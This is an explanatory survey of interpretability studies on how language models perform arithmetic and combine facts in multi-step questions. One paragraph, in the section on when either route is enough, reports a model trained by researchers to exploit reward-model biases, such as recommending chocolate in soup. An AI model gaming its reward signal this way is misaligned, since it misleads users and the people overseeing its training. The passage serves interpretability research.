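For 36 + 59 and period 10, this is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which comes to −1, the cosine of 180°. The formula multiplies values computed from a by values computed from b, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this step. They showed that certain attention heads bring the two helices to the final position, that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and that later layers turn it into an answer. Their explanation of how those MLPs combine the two helices is a hypothesis. At least one other method is known, which small transformers use for modular addition.

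The helix also predicts much of what individual neurons do. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a+b preserved roughly 75% of the model's performance with the real inputs.

GPT-J may represent numbers on circles because a line is not precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100, and the fit was excellent (R² = 0.997). But when they did addition by summing positions on the line and taking the nearest number, the result was right less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

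### Llama's addition module

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found the neurons that do much of this in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They were studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama answers this by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. It represents the months on a circle with period 12, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

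The evidence comes from patching between the two kinds of question. The researchers took the relevant part of the model's activity on "six months after August" and pasted it into an ordinary addition problem. In a typical case, the model then answered 14. Across all the months questions, this produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. Patching in the other direction turned sums into months.

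*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, describes the mechanism as several small additions done in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders after division by 2 are both 0 and add to 0. The remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 3, which add to 4. The last digits add to 14, which ends in 4, so the result for the last digit is 4. Together with the results from the larger circles, these identify 14 as the answer.

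In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, account for most of what that MLP contributes to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86%, and most of that loss was on problems with two large numbers, probably because the search had missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its result to its own circle. The group with period 2 has only two neurons. One responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Without these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as expected if the circles with short periods refine a rough estimate.

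The neurons may also perform the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two values from its input and multiplies them. On the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value mainly from the first number and the other mainly from the second. Multiplying these would give the kind of product the formula needs. For plain addition, though, all 28 neurons used a mix of the two numbers for both values, so this remains a guess about how the model computes the sum.

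Llama gets many long questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues copied its activity from such failures into an addition problem, the model gave the right sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. It had often worked out the number but failed to turn it into a month. The study does not establish how the model makes that conversion when it succeeds.

The researchers could steer the model's answers by changing the circles alone only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire therefore calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". Something else in the network probably also contributes to the answer.

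### Rival mechanisms or two descriptions of one?

The neuron that responds to an even plus an odd number could appear in either account. It follows a simple parity rule, so it belongs in Nikankin and colleagues' bag of rules, but its activity also rises and falls with period 2, which makes it part of a circle. Many of the rules in the bag concern remainders, and any such rule is periodic. To that extent, the two accounts describe the same thing, with the rules describing it neuron by neuron and the circles describing it as a whole.

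The two claims are not quite the same, however. If a neuron responds only to results between 150 and 180, it can't simply be part of a circle with period 100, because it would then respond again between 250 and 280. Nikankin and colleagues regarded the periodic features reported in earlier work as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark partly agree. They think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified method, perhaps along with others, because the helix for the sum explained less in it than in GPT-J, and some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama look unlike anything in GPT-J.

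The percentages reported for the two accounts measure different things, so comparing them can't settle which account is better. The 96% is for a circuit of whole components and would be just as high if all the rules were misdescribed. The 91% is the share of neurons that got a label. The 75% comes from the most demanding test, in which the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with their own description of them, but that test was on GPT-J. The 86% in the Goodfire study comes from keeping the real neurons in one layer and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. None of these studies ran both descriptions through the same test on the same model.

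The 28 neurons suggest how the accounts fit together. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons in a group each push in their own direction on their circle, and the pushes add up to an arrow pointing at the right remainder. The order of the pushes doesn't matter, so "bag" is fair. But "heuristics" suggests rules that are usually right, and a set of neurons whose errors cancel looks more like a method. Under either description, the steps justify the answer, as Haiku's did.

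### Looking one digit ahead

GPT-J and Llama can write a three-digit answer as one token. Other models, including Gemma and Mistral's models, write numbers digit by digit from the left. This is awkward for addition because carries move from right to left, so the first digit may depend on all the others.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, February 2025) proposed that models handle carries by looking exactly one column ahead. Suppose a model is adding k numbers and the digits in the next column add up to t. The carry into that column can be anything from 0 to c, where c is 9k/10 rounded down, so the carry out of it is either t/10 or (t + c)/10, both rounded down. If these are equal, looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry. Otherwise, the model has to guess.

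With two numbers, c is 1, and the guess is needed only when the digits in the next column add up to 9. Take 147 + 255. The hundreds digits give 1 + 2 = 3, plus any carry from the tens. The tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, so they carry 1 only if the units do. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, which carries 1, so the tens become 10, the hundreds become 4, and the answer is 402. A model that takes account of the tens but not the units can't tell whether the first digit should be 3 or 4, and once it has written a 3, it can't change it.

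More numbers mean more ways for this to happen. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. The units could carry as much as 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The units actually add up to 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens to 30 and makes the carry into the hundreds 3. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the answer, 901, begins with 9, but a model that looks only one column ahead might equally well begin with 8.

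The models fail roughly where this rule predicts. In an expanded version of the study later in 2025, Baeumel and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 100 problems of each kind. It always got the first digit right when the tens column alone determined the carry. When the tens added up to 9, it got the first digit right 77% of the time if the units produced a carry and 71% of the time if they didn't. Llama-3 had no trouble with three-digit sums, since it writes all three digits at once, but both it and the much larger Llama-3-70B had trouble with six-digit sums, where they have to write the first three digits before the last three. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the thousands digit was 79% without carries, 67% with a carry from the next column, and 48% when the carry came from further right.

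They also tested whether the model uses the carry from the next column. *Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier study from the same group, had found neurons in Gemma-2-9B that handle the tens digit. The researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a problem with a carry, such as 347 + 482, into one without, such as 347 + 231. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up rose by 49. This is the clearest case so far of a model using a carry. It also complicates the suggestion in *Modular Arithmetic* that carries have their own mechanisms, because here the neurons for the tens digit pass the carry on. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes could read carries from a model's activity with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19, but this is evidence only that the model represents carries, not that it uses them.

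However, the strict version of the rule underestimates the models' accuracy. It predicts 50% accuracy when the next column leaves the carry open, but Mistral was right about three-quarters of the time on such problems, and Gemma-2-9B was right 94% of the time with a carry and 80% without. Always guessing "carry" can't explain this, since it would raise one figure and lower the other. The models must be using some information from beyond the next column.

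Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on performance, which they put at 97.4% for the first digit of a two-number sum. They calculated this by treating all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. But random digits add up to 9, the most common total, one time in ten, so a model that picks between two answers at random in those cases should be right about 95% of the time. Mistral's 94% is close to that, and Gemma-2-9B's 98.8% is above both figures.

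The rule also doesn't explain every error in longer sums. In the first version of the study, Mistral's accuracy on whole answers fell from 93% with two numbers to 42% with four. With four numbers, it got the last digit wrong more than a third of the time, even though that digit doesn't depend on any carry.

### What the mistakes reveal

Correct methods of addition all give the same answers when they work, so mistakes are often the best evidence of which one a model is using. A pupil who forgets to carry will be 10 too low, but only when the units add up to 10 or more. GPT-J gets about one in five two-digit problems wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are 10 too low and 28% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were 10 too low did not come mainly from problems that need a carry. Errors of 10 in either direction do fit the circles, because numbers such as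 85, 95 and 105 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 and differ only on the large circle and the line.

When models that write answers digit by digit get the first digit wrong, they seem to pick the remaining digits to keep the total about the right size. Baeumel and colleagues report that when such a model begins the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 instead of a 4, it tends to write 391. Forgetting the carry should produce 301, which is much further from the correct answer of 401. Similarly, a model that begins the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 tends to write 400 rather than 498, when the correct answer is 398.

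This hints at a rough sense of the total behind the separate digits, and a more recent study makes that idea precise. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, published in June 2026, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model doesn't represent a carry as simply 0, 1 or 2, but estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down. They call it the carry potential:

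Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the model's estimate is slightly off, 1.02 becomes 0.99 and the carry disappears. On this view distant columns do count, but each counts a tenth as much as the one before it, so noise easily drowns them out. That would explain why models fail on cascading carries and still do better than a coin toss.

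In Qwen's last layer, problems with the same column total lie along a path, ordered by their carry potential, and the model's mistakes cluster where the path crosses from one digit to the next. Probes could often recover the correct digit from the model's activity even when it wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used probes for the column total and the carry potential to detect such mistakes and correct some of them as the model generated its answer. Most of this evidence comes from maps and probes of the final layer, so it is stronger evidence that Qwen represents the carry potential than that the model's answer depends on it.

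A pair of sums with the same answer could separate the two accounts. In 256 + 142 = 398, the tens add up to 9, so a model that looks only one digit ahead can't determine whether to carry into the hundreds. In 149 + 249 = 398, the tens add up to 8, so the same model should be able to rule out a carry whatever the units are. But the carry potential is 0.98 in both, so the sums should be equally hard for a model that relies on a noisy estimate of it. Mistral seems to fit the one-digit rule better, since it made no first-digit errors on 100 sums in which the units carried and the tens added up to less than 9, presumably including some where they added up to 8. Qwen3-4B might do worse on such sums because its representation is smoother.

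## The capital of the state containing Dallas: a two-step route beside a direct one

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both of its routes to add 36 and 59. With facts, two routes can each lead to the whole answer, which makes it much harder to find out which one the answer depended on. A well-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), from the same Anthropic team that studied Haiku's addition, traced this answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas, but also has a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

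### Two ways from Dallas to Austin

The team drew an attribution graph for the prompt and sorted its features into groups by hand. The "Texas" group contains features for various aspects of the state, including one for its law and government. The "capital" group contains features for the word "capital" and features for the general idea of a capital, which also respond to the equivalent words in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "say a capital" group contains features that raise the scores of capitals' names. The "say Austin" group includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas, but its main effect here is to make "Austin" more likely.

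In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state", and the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the score of Austin, partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. But another arrow runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to a "coherent feedforward loop", a common pattern in biology in which one thing affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with both effects in the same direction.

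Almost every prompt the team examined involved several routes, though they don't always overlap this much. The 18-layer model, a research model smaller than Haiku, completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues found that one route leads from Jordan's name to basketball, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller one on the other route. The second route can't pick out basketball by itself, whereas the shortcut from Dallas leads specifically to Austin.

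### Suppressing Dallas and replacing Texas

To test the graph on Haiku itself, the team suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to minus twice their normal activity. Normally, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became inactive, but the "say a capital" features stayed mostly active. Haiku then gave the capitals of other states, with 34% for Albany and 33% for Sacramento. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", Haiku no longer answered with a capital. The model evidently identifies the state and processes "capital" separately, then combines the two.

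If Haiku reaches Austin through Texas, then replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. The team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places, some of which aren't states at all. The results reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* were:

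| City in the other prompt | What replaced Texas | Strength of the new features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The prompt still contained "state" and "Dallas" in every case. The intervention had to be much stronger for places outside the United States, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the already active mechanism.

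These results are very hard to explain if Haiku has only memorised a sentence about Dallas and represents Texas without using it. The later parts of the model must use these features to identify the place and find its capital, because the swaps produced five different wrong answers, each predictable from the place swapped in. The Texas features were also active before the team changed anything, so they very probably contributed to the original answer.

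The swap shows that the represented state can control Haiku's answer. It doesn't show that Haiku needed to represent Texas to say "Austin", because the direct route might have been enough by itself.

### When either route would be enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two routes simply add to Austin's score. The route through Texas adds 2 points and the direct route adds 3. Austin wins if it scores more than its strongest rival, Houston, which scores 1.

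| Change to the model | Austin | Sacramento | Houston | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | 1 | Austin |
| Remove the Texas route | 3 | 0 | 1 | Austin |
| Remove the direct route | 2 | 0 | 1 | Austin |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Houston |
| Set Texas to −2× and California to 2× | −4 + 3 = −1 | 4 | 1 | Sacramento |

Either route alone would be enough for the model to answer "Austin", so it doesn't need the step through Texas. The direct route also contributes more to the answer. Yet swapping Texas for California in the model's representations, as in the last row, still changes the answer to "Sacramento".

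This is partly because the intervention is strong. Setting the Texas features to minus twice their normal activity turns their support for Austin into opposition, which cancels the direct route. In the invented example, swapping the two states at normal strength would leave Austin with 3 points and Sacramento with 2, so the model would still answer "Austin".

A swap at normal strength wouldn't settle the question either. Let T be the contribution of the Texas route, D that of the direct route, and θ the score of the strongest rival. The swap produces Sacramento if T is greater than both D and θ. But the Texas route was necessary only if D was too small to beat θ. If T is 3, D is 2 and θ is 1, the swap succeeds even though the direct route would have been enough to produce Austin.

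Looking at scores or probabilities, not just the final answer, makes the Texas route's contribution much easier to detect. In the table, removing that route cuts Austin's lead over Houston from 4 points to 2. If these were the only two candidates, Austin's probability would fall from 98% to 88%. Ameisen and colleagues similarly consider necessity too strict a standard for their own tests when several mechanisms work in parallel, because a mechanism can be important without being necessary.

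A weak route can also decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was that they scored recipes higher for including chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" with a probability of 49%. Most of the support for this answer came from features for ordinary recipe topics such as herbs, and the route through features for the reward models' biases was weak. Yet when the team suppressed the bias features, the most likely answer became "Vegetables". But they had again pushed the features well below zero, so this doesn't show that merely removing the weak route would have changed the answer.

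A better test for Dallas would remove each route separately without reversing it. To isolate the direct route, researchers could remove the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal level. Any fall in Austin's score would then come from routes that don't pass through those Texas features. Researchers could also remove only the Texas features, and then remove both sets together.

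### How direct is the direct route?

The swaps test only the route through Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakens both routes, so the main evidence for the direct route is the arrow in the graph. That graph describes a substitute model rather than Haiku itself.

An arrow that looks direct may hide intermediate steps. In the stand-in, a single feature can affect all later layers, which makes the graphs easier to read but shortens the chains in them. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A stand-in with separate features for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, and their preferred version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. That version also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If Dallas and Texas features do something similar in Haiku, some of what looks like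 a direct effect of Dallas might involve Texas.

The correction terms that make the stand-in's output match Haiku's appear in the graphs as *error nodes*. These affect other nodes but have no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace where their influence comes from. Error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. On the Dallas prompt, they could hide a third route or part of either known route.

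Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. The method works badly on prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, on obscure names, and on long chains of internal steps, where errors accumulate. It also works badly when the important computation happens in attention. For example, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

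The Dallas prompt suits the method well because it is short, involves famous places and takes only two steps. It shows that the two routes can exist side by side, but measuring how often models rely on shortcuts for such questions takes many more prompts.

### Backup components in GPT-2 Small

Even an experiment that removed only one route could give a misleading result, because backup components may make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

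The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight others that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisits this case. In the intact model, "Mary" scores 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing the three main heads lowers this lead only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who saw only this small drop might conclude that the three main heads hardly matter.

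Gong and colleagues wanted a way to find backups without knowing in advance where they are. Testing the heads one at a time in the intact model doesn't work well, because a backup with nothing to do looks much like a head that is irrelevant. They prove that the two can be impossible to tell apart using measurements of each component in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice. If S is the set of main heads and u is another head, the score is

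growth(u) = size of the effect of removing u after removing S − size of the effect of removing u with S in place.

A backup head should have a large score because removing it matters much more once the main heads are gone. A head that is irrelevant, or that matters equally with and without the main heads, should score near zero. The method doesn't require the right answer because it compares the model's whole range of predictions with and without the head.

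The researchers ranked GPT-2 Small's other 141 heads in this way. If one picks a known backup and another head at random, the backup ranks higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tried removing other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage as losing the original three. The figure then fell to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the original three and not just a general reaction to damage. Despite the 94% figure, the top of the ranking included a fair number of heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed as backups.

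To test whether the highest-ranked heads did the repairing, the researchers removed the main heads again while holding the top eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by a further 0.90 points. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, with a lot of variation. Adding the top eight to the known circuit also reduced the gap between how the circuit and the whole model responded to losing the main heads, from 0.47 to 0.24.

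The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that the method chose for a task with repeated text always did better than random ones, but they beat the next most obvious candidates in only five. The method also needs someone to specify the main components first. For the Dallas prompt, that would mean identifying the parts that represent Texas, removing them, and checking what becomes important. An attribution graph of the normal run could easily miss a backup, since by default it includes only active features.

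Not every mechanism seems to have a backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four open models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" favours a thing. Removing the 20 most important connections eliminated over 90% of the circuit's measured effect in every model. When the researchers removed the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong replacement. One of the four models was GPT-2 Small, so the same model can have backups for one task and apparently none for another.

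### Repair or the release of a counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair by backup components is instead the effect of components that oppose a signal all the time, which they call *counterweights*. In their view, removing the signal ends this opposition.

Ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two explanations well because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of a signal gradually. They gave four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families factual statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the activity of each core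 neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activity on the two statements and Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original. The "dose" λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 when it doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement.

If a later component were a spare that switched on when needed, its contribution should stay flat until the core's signal became weak enough, and then rise. The researchers found something close to a straight line:

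E(λ) = own + γλ.

E is how much the component supports the right verdict, "own" is the part of that support that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on. Suppose a component has an own value of 0 and a γ of −1. Normally, it takes 1 point away from the right verdict. When an experimenter removes the core's signal, λ becomes 0 and the component takes away nothing. The verdict loses less support than expected because the component has stopped opposing it, which can be mistaken for repair.

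Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected components whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the network. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the responses at −0.5 and 0.5 fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The size of a component's slope correlated with how closely its weights aligned with the core's, which suggests the connection is a permanent part of the network.

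Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed the straight line, all of them counterweights. This fits some of what Gong and colleagues found. The eight known backups contributed 0.57 points before the main heads were removed, and contributed more as the researchers removed more of those heads. A head with a negative slope can still help the right answer under normal conditions if its own value is large enough. The two teams measured contributions differently, so they may be describing much the same behaviour, but neither study settles whether some of the heads are genuine spares. The main evidence for the straight line also comes from a single kind of true-or-false question.

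The two explanations have different consequences for detecting a bypass. A true spare plays no part in the original answer, so the removed component may have produced that answer alone, even if the model still gives it without that component. With a counterweight, the removed component contributed more than the drop in score suggests, because part of its contribution offset the counterweight.

Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature late in Haiku's network that lowers the score of "Austin" when Austin is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, though they aren't sure. If this feature becomes less active as support for Austin falls, removing the Texas features would also reduce this lowering effect. The fall in Austin's score would then understate how much the Texas features had contributed.

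## Two-step factual questions answered from word association

Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by first identifying the state as Texas and partly by a more direct route. To measure how often models use the intermediate step, researchers need thousands of questions that models can't answer by word association alone, and these are harder to write than they seem.

A standard example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984 and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. Researchers write such a question as

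r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃.

Here e₁ is Johansson, r₁ maps a person to their year of birth, r₂ maps a year to the country that hosted the Games, and e₃ is the United States. The *bridge entity*, e₂ = r₁(e₁), is 1984, which does not appear in the question.

A model could name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without working out that the year was 1984, in at least two ways. Johansson is American, so a lot of training text mentions her near "United States", and the model may have learned to associate the two. Or it may ignore her and answer "United States", which is a decent guess whoever the question is about because the country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other.

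### A test without the usual shortcuts

In November 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues published SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-step questions that covers 17 types of relation and is designed to block both shortcuts. To block the first, they needed to know which subjects and answers appeared together in a model's training data. Most companies don't publish that data, so the team searched a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents and excluded questions whose subject and answer appeared together there. The Johansson question would presumably fail this check. The team also removed questions that a model could guess from only part of the wording.

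They tested 41 models, which had to answer at once without writing out any steps. A model can't combine facts it doesn't know, so the main measure, *latent composability*, counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-step answer right) / (questions with both single facts right).

The best models scored over 80% when the intermediate answer was a country and about 5% when it was a year. So a model can correctly answer when someone was born and what happened in that year, but still almost never combine the two facts.

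By the same standards, about 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered through shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three once the direct shortcuts are removed.

Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models and could read out the bridge more often in the groups of questions that models were good at combining, such as those with a country in the middle, than in the groups where models did badly. This difference in frequency doesn't support Pan and colleagues' stronger version of the finding, that questions open to shortcuts bypass the bridge "entirely". It also doesn't show that the bridge produced the right answers, since countries might be easier to read out of a model than years.

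### Absent, idle or used

When a model answers a two-step question, the bridge, or middle step, may be *absent* from the model's internal activity, *idle* (represented but with no effect on the answer), or *used* to produce the answer. An idle bridge counts as a bypass only when the answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, the problem is that the model represents the middle step but fails to get from it to the correct answer.

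The common experiments differ in how well they separate these cases:

| Experiment | Bridge absent | Bridge idle | Bridge used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answers | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Usually right |
| Read out the bridge | Not found | Found | Found |
| Swap in the bridge from a similar question | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to match |

These are the expected results if each experiment works perfectly. But a reading may fail because of the tool, and a swap may copy more than the bridge. If the copied activity already contains the other question's answer, the model may give that answer without taking the second step.

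Accuracy has improved a lot since SOCRATES. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, tests models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and it is hard to see how word association would link Tesla to radon. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 17% and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, and these scores rose to 31% and 60% when the question was followed by meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. There is a small chance that Gemini was reasoning out of sight, because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

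This is good evidence that newer models combine facts. But the test measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether a model represented the number 86 or used it to reach radon. The figures also count every question, so they aren't directly comparable with those for SOCRATES, which count only questions where the model knew both facts.

Swapping one internal representation for another gives more direct evidence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this in a model that takes both images and text. The researchers showed it a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital, and it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When they changed the parts of its internal activity related to the country, but not the flag or the question, it answered "Athens, Attica". Later steps can evidently take the country from this representation and work out the rest. The same kind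 of change failed when the question asked for the code of the airport that serves the capital. Across the questions they tested, the researchers could control the answer better when they also changed the representation of the capital.

### The layer at which the bridge forms

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that a model's lower layers generally work out the bridge, which is the answer to the first step, and the upper layers use it to find the final answer. If the bridge forms in a late layer, the few layers that remain may no longer hold the fact needed for the second step.

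The researchers tested this by *back-patching*. They fed the model's activity from a later layer into an earlier one, so the bridge passed through the early layers a second time. This often turned a wrong answer into a right one. In those cases, the model probably had the bridge but couldn't use it. However, back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which may account for some of the improvement.

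Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order does not hold on longer questions. They used Patchscopes, a method in which a researcher copies a model's activity from one prompt into a placeholder in another and sees what the model writes about it. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps, keeping only those the model answered correctly. On two-step questions, Llama's bridge became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-step questions, the first bridge became readable at layer 5.6 and the final answer earlier, at layer 4.2.

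If a model forms its answer before it identifies the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two steps, then the answer can't have come from the bridge. Liu and colleagues think the model makes an early, intuitive guess, and that deeper layers then select from what it has recalled. They corrupted the activity at particular positions and layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The early guess mattered more in the weaker model and on longer questions.

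Readings from such early layers are noisy, though the order on Llama's four-step questions stayed the same under two kinds of filtering. Liu and colleagues say they saw no inversion on two-step questions, but in the unfiltered readings from GPT-J at the position of the subject, the answer appeared slightly before the bridge, at layer 3.8 compared with 4.4. Even a two-step question may therefore trigger a direct association very early.

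*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) partly explains when models answer two-step questions directly. On tasks such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth, a model sometimes produces a detectable intermediate value and sometimes goes straight to the answer without one. It tends to go straight to the answer when adding roughly the same vector to every subject gives the right result, since the intermediate step is then of little use.

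### Facts that models never learned to combine

One possible reason a model fails to combine two facts it knows is that it hasn't seen those facts, or facts like them, together. Invented facts are useful for testing this because no model has seen them before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts they had been fine-tuned on, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

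In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when a person's friend was born.

For some of the people, the researchers then added training text that combined two facts. Accuracy on two-step questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, even for those left out of the later question-answering practice. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% under all nine versions of the training text.

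Accuracy stayed at 2% when the added text named the friend in ordinary sentences, but rose to 54% when the sentences left the friend's name out. If a sentence gives the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend without naming the friend, a model can memorise it as a single fact about Zinedine. Shortcuts like this may therefore account for most of the 76%. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people and not a general way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1%, which is consistent with that explanation.

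Questions with more steps can also require much more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts and on questions that combined them. In their larger dataset, the models needed ten times as many training questions to learn three-step questions as two-step ones, and a hundred times as many to learn four-step ones. This increase seems to come mainly from the number of possible combinations rather than the number of steps. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions without extra data.

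With enough data, these models computed the bridges one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues found the bridges with probes and then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on them.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can correctly work out the intermediate answer to a two-step question and then fail to use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about meaningless symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts could also appear in its two-step training questions. After training, it could answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from that 95%, and with longer training it could do so even when the first fact came from the other 5%. When the second fact came from the other 5%, accuracy stayed near chance.

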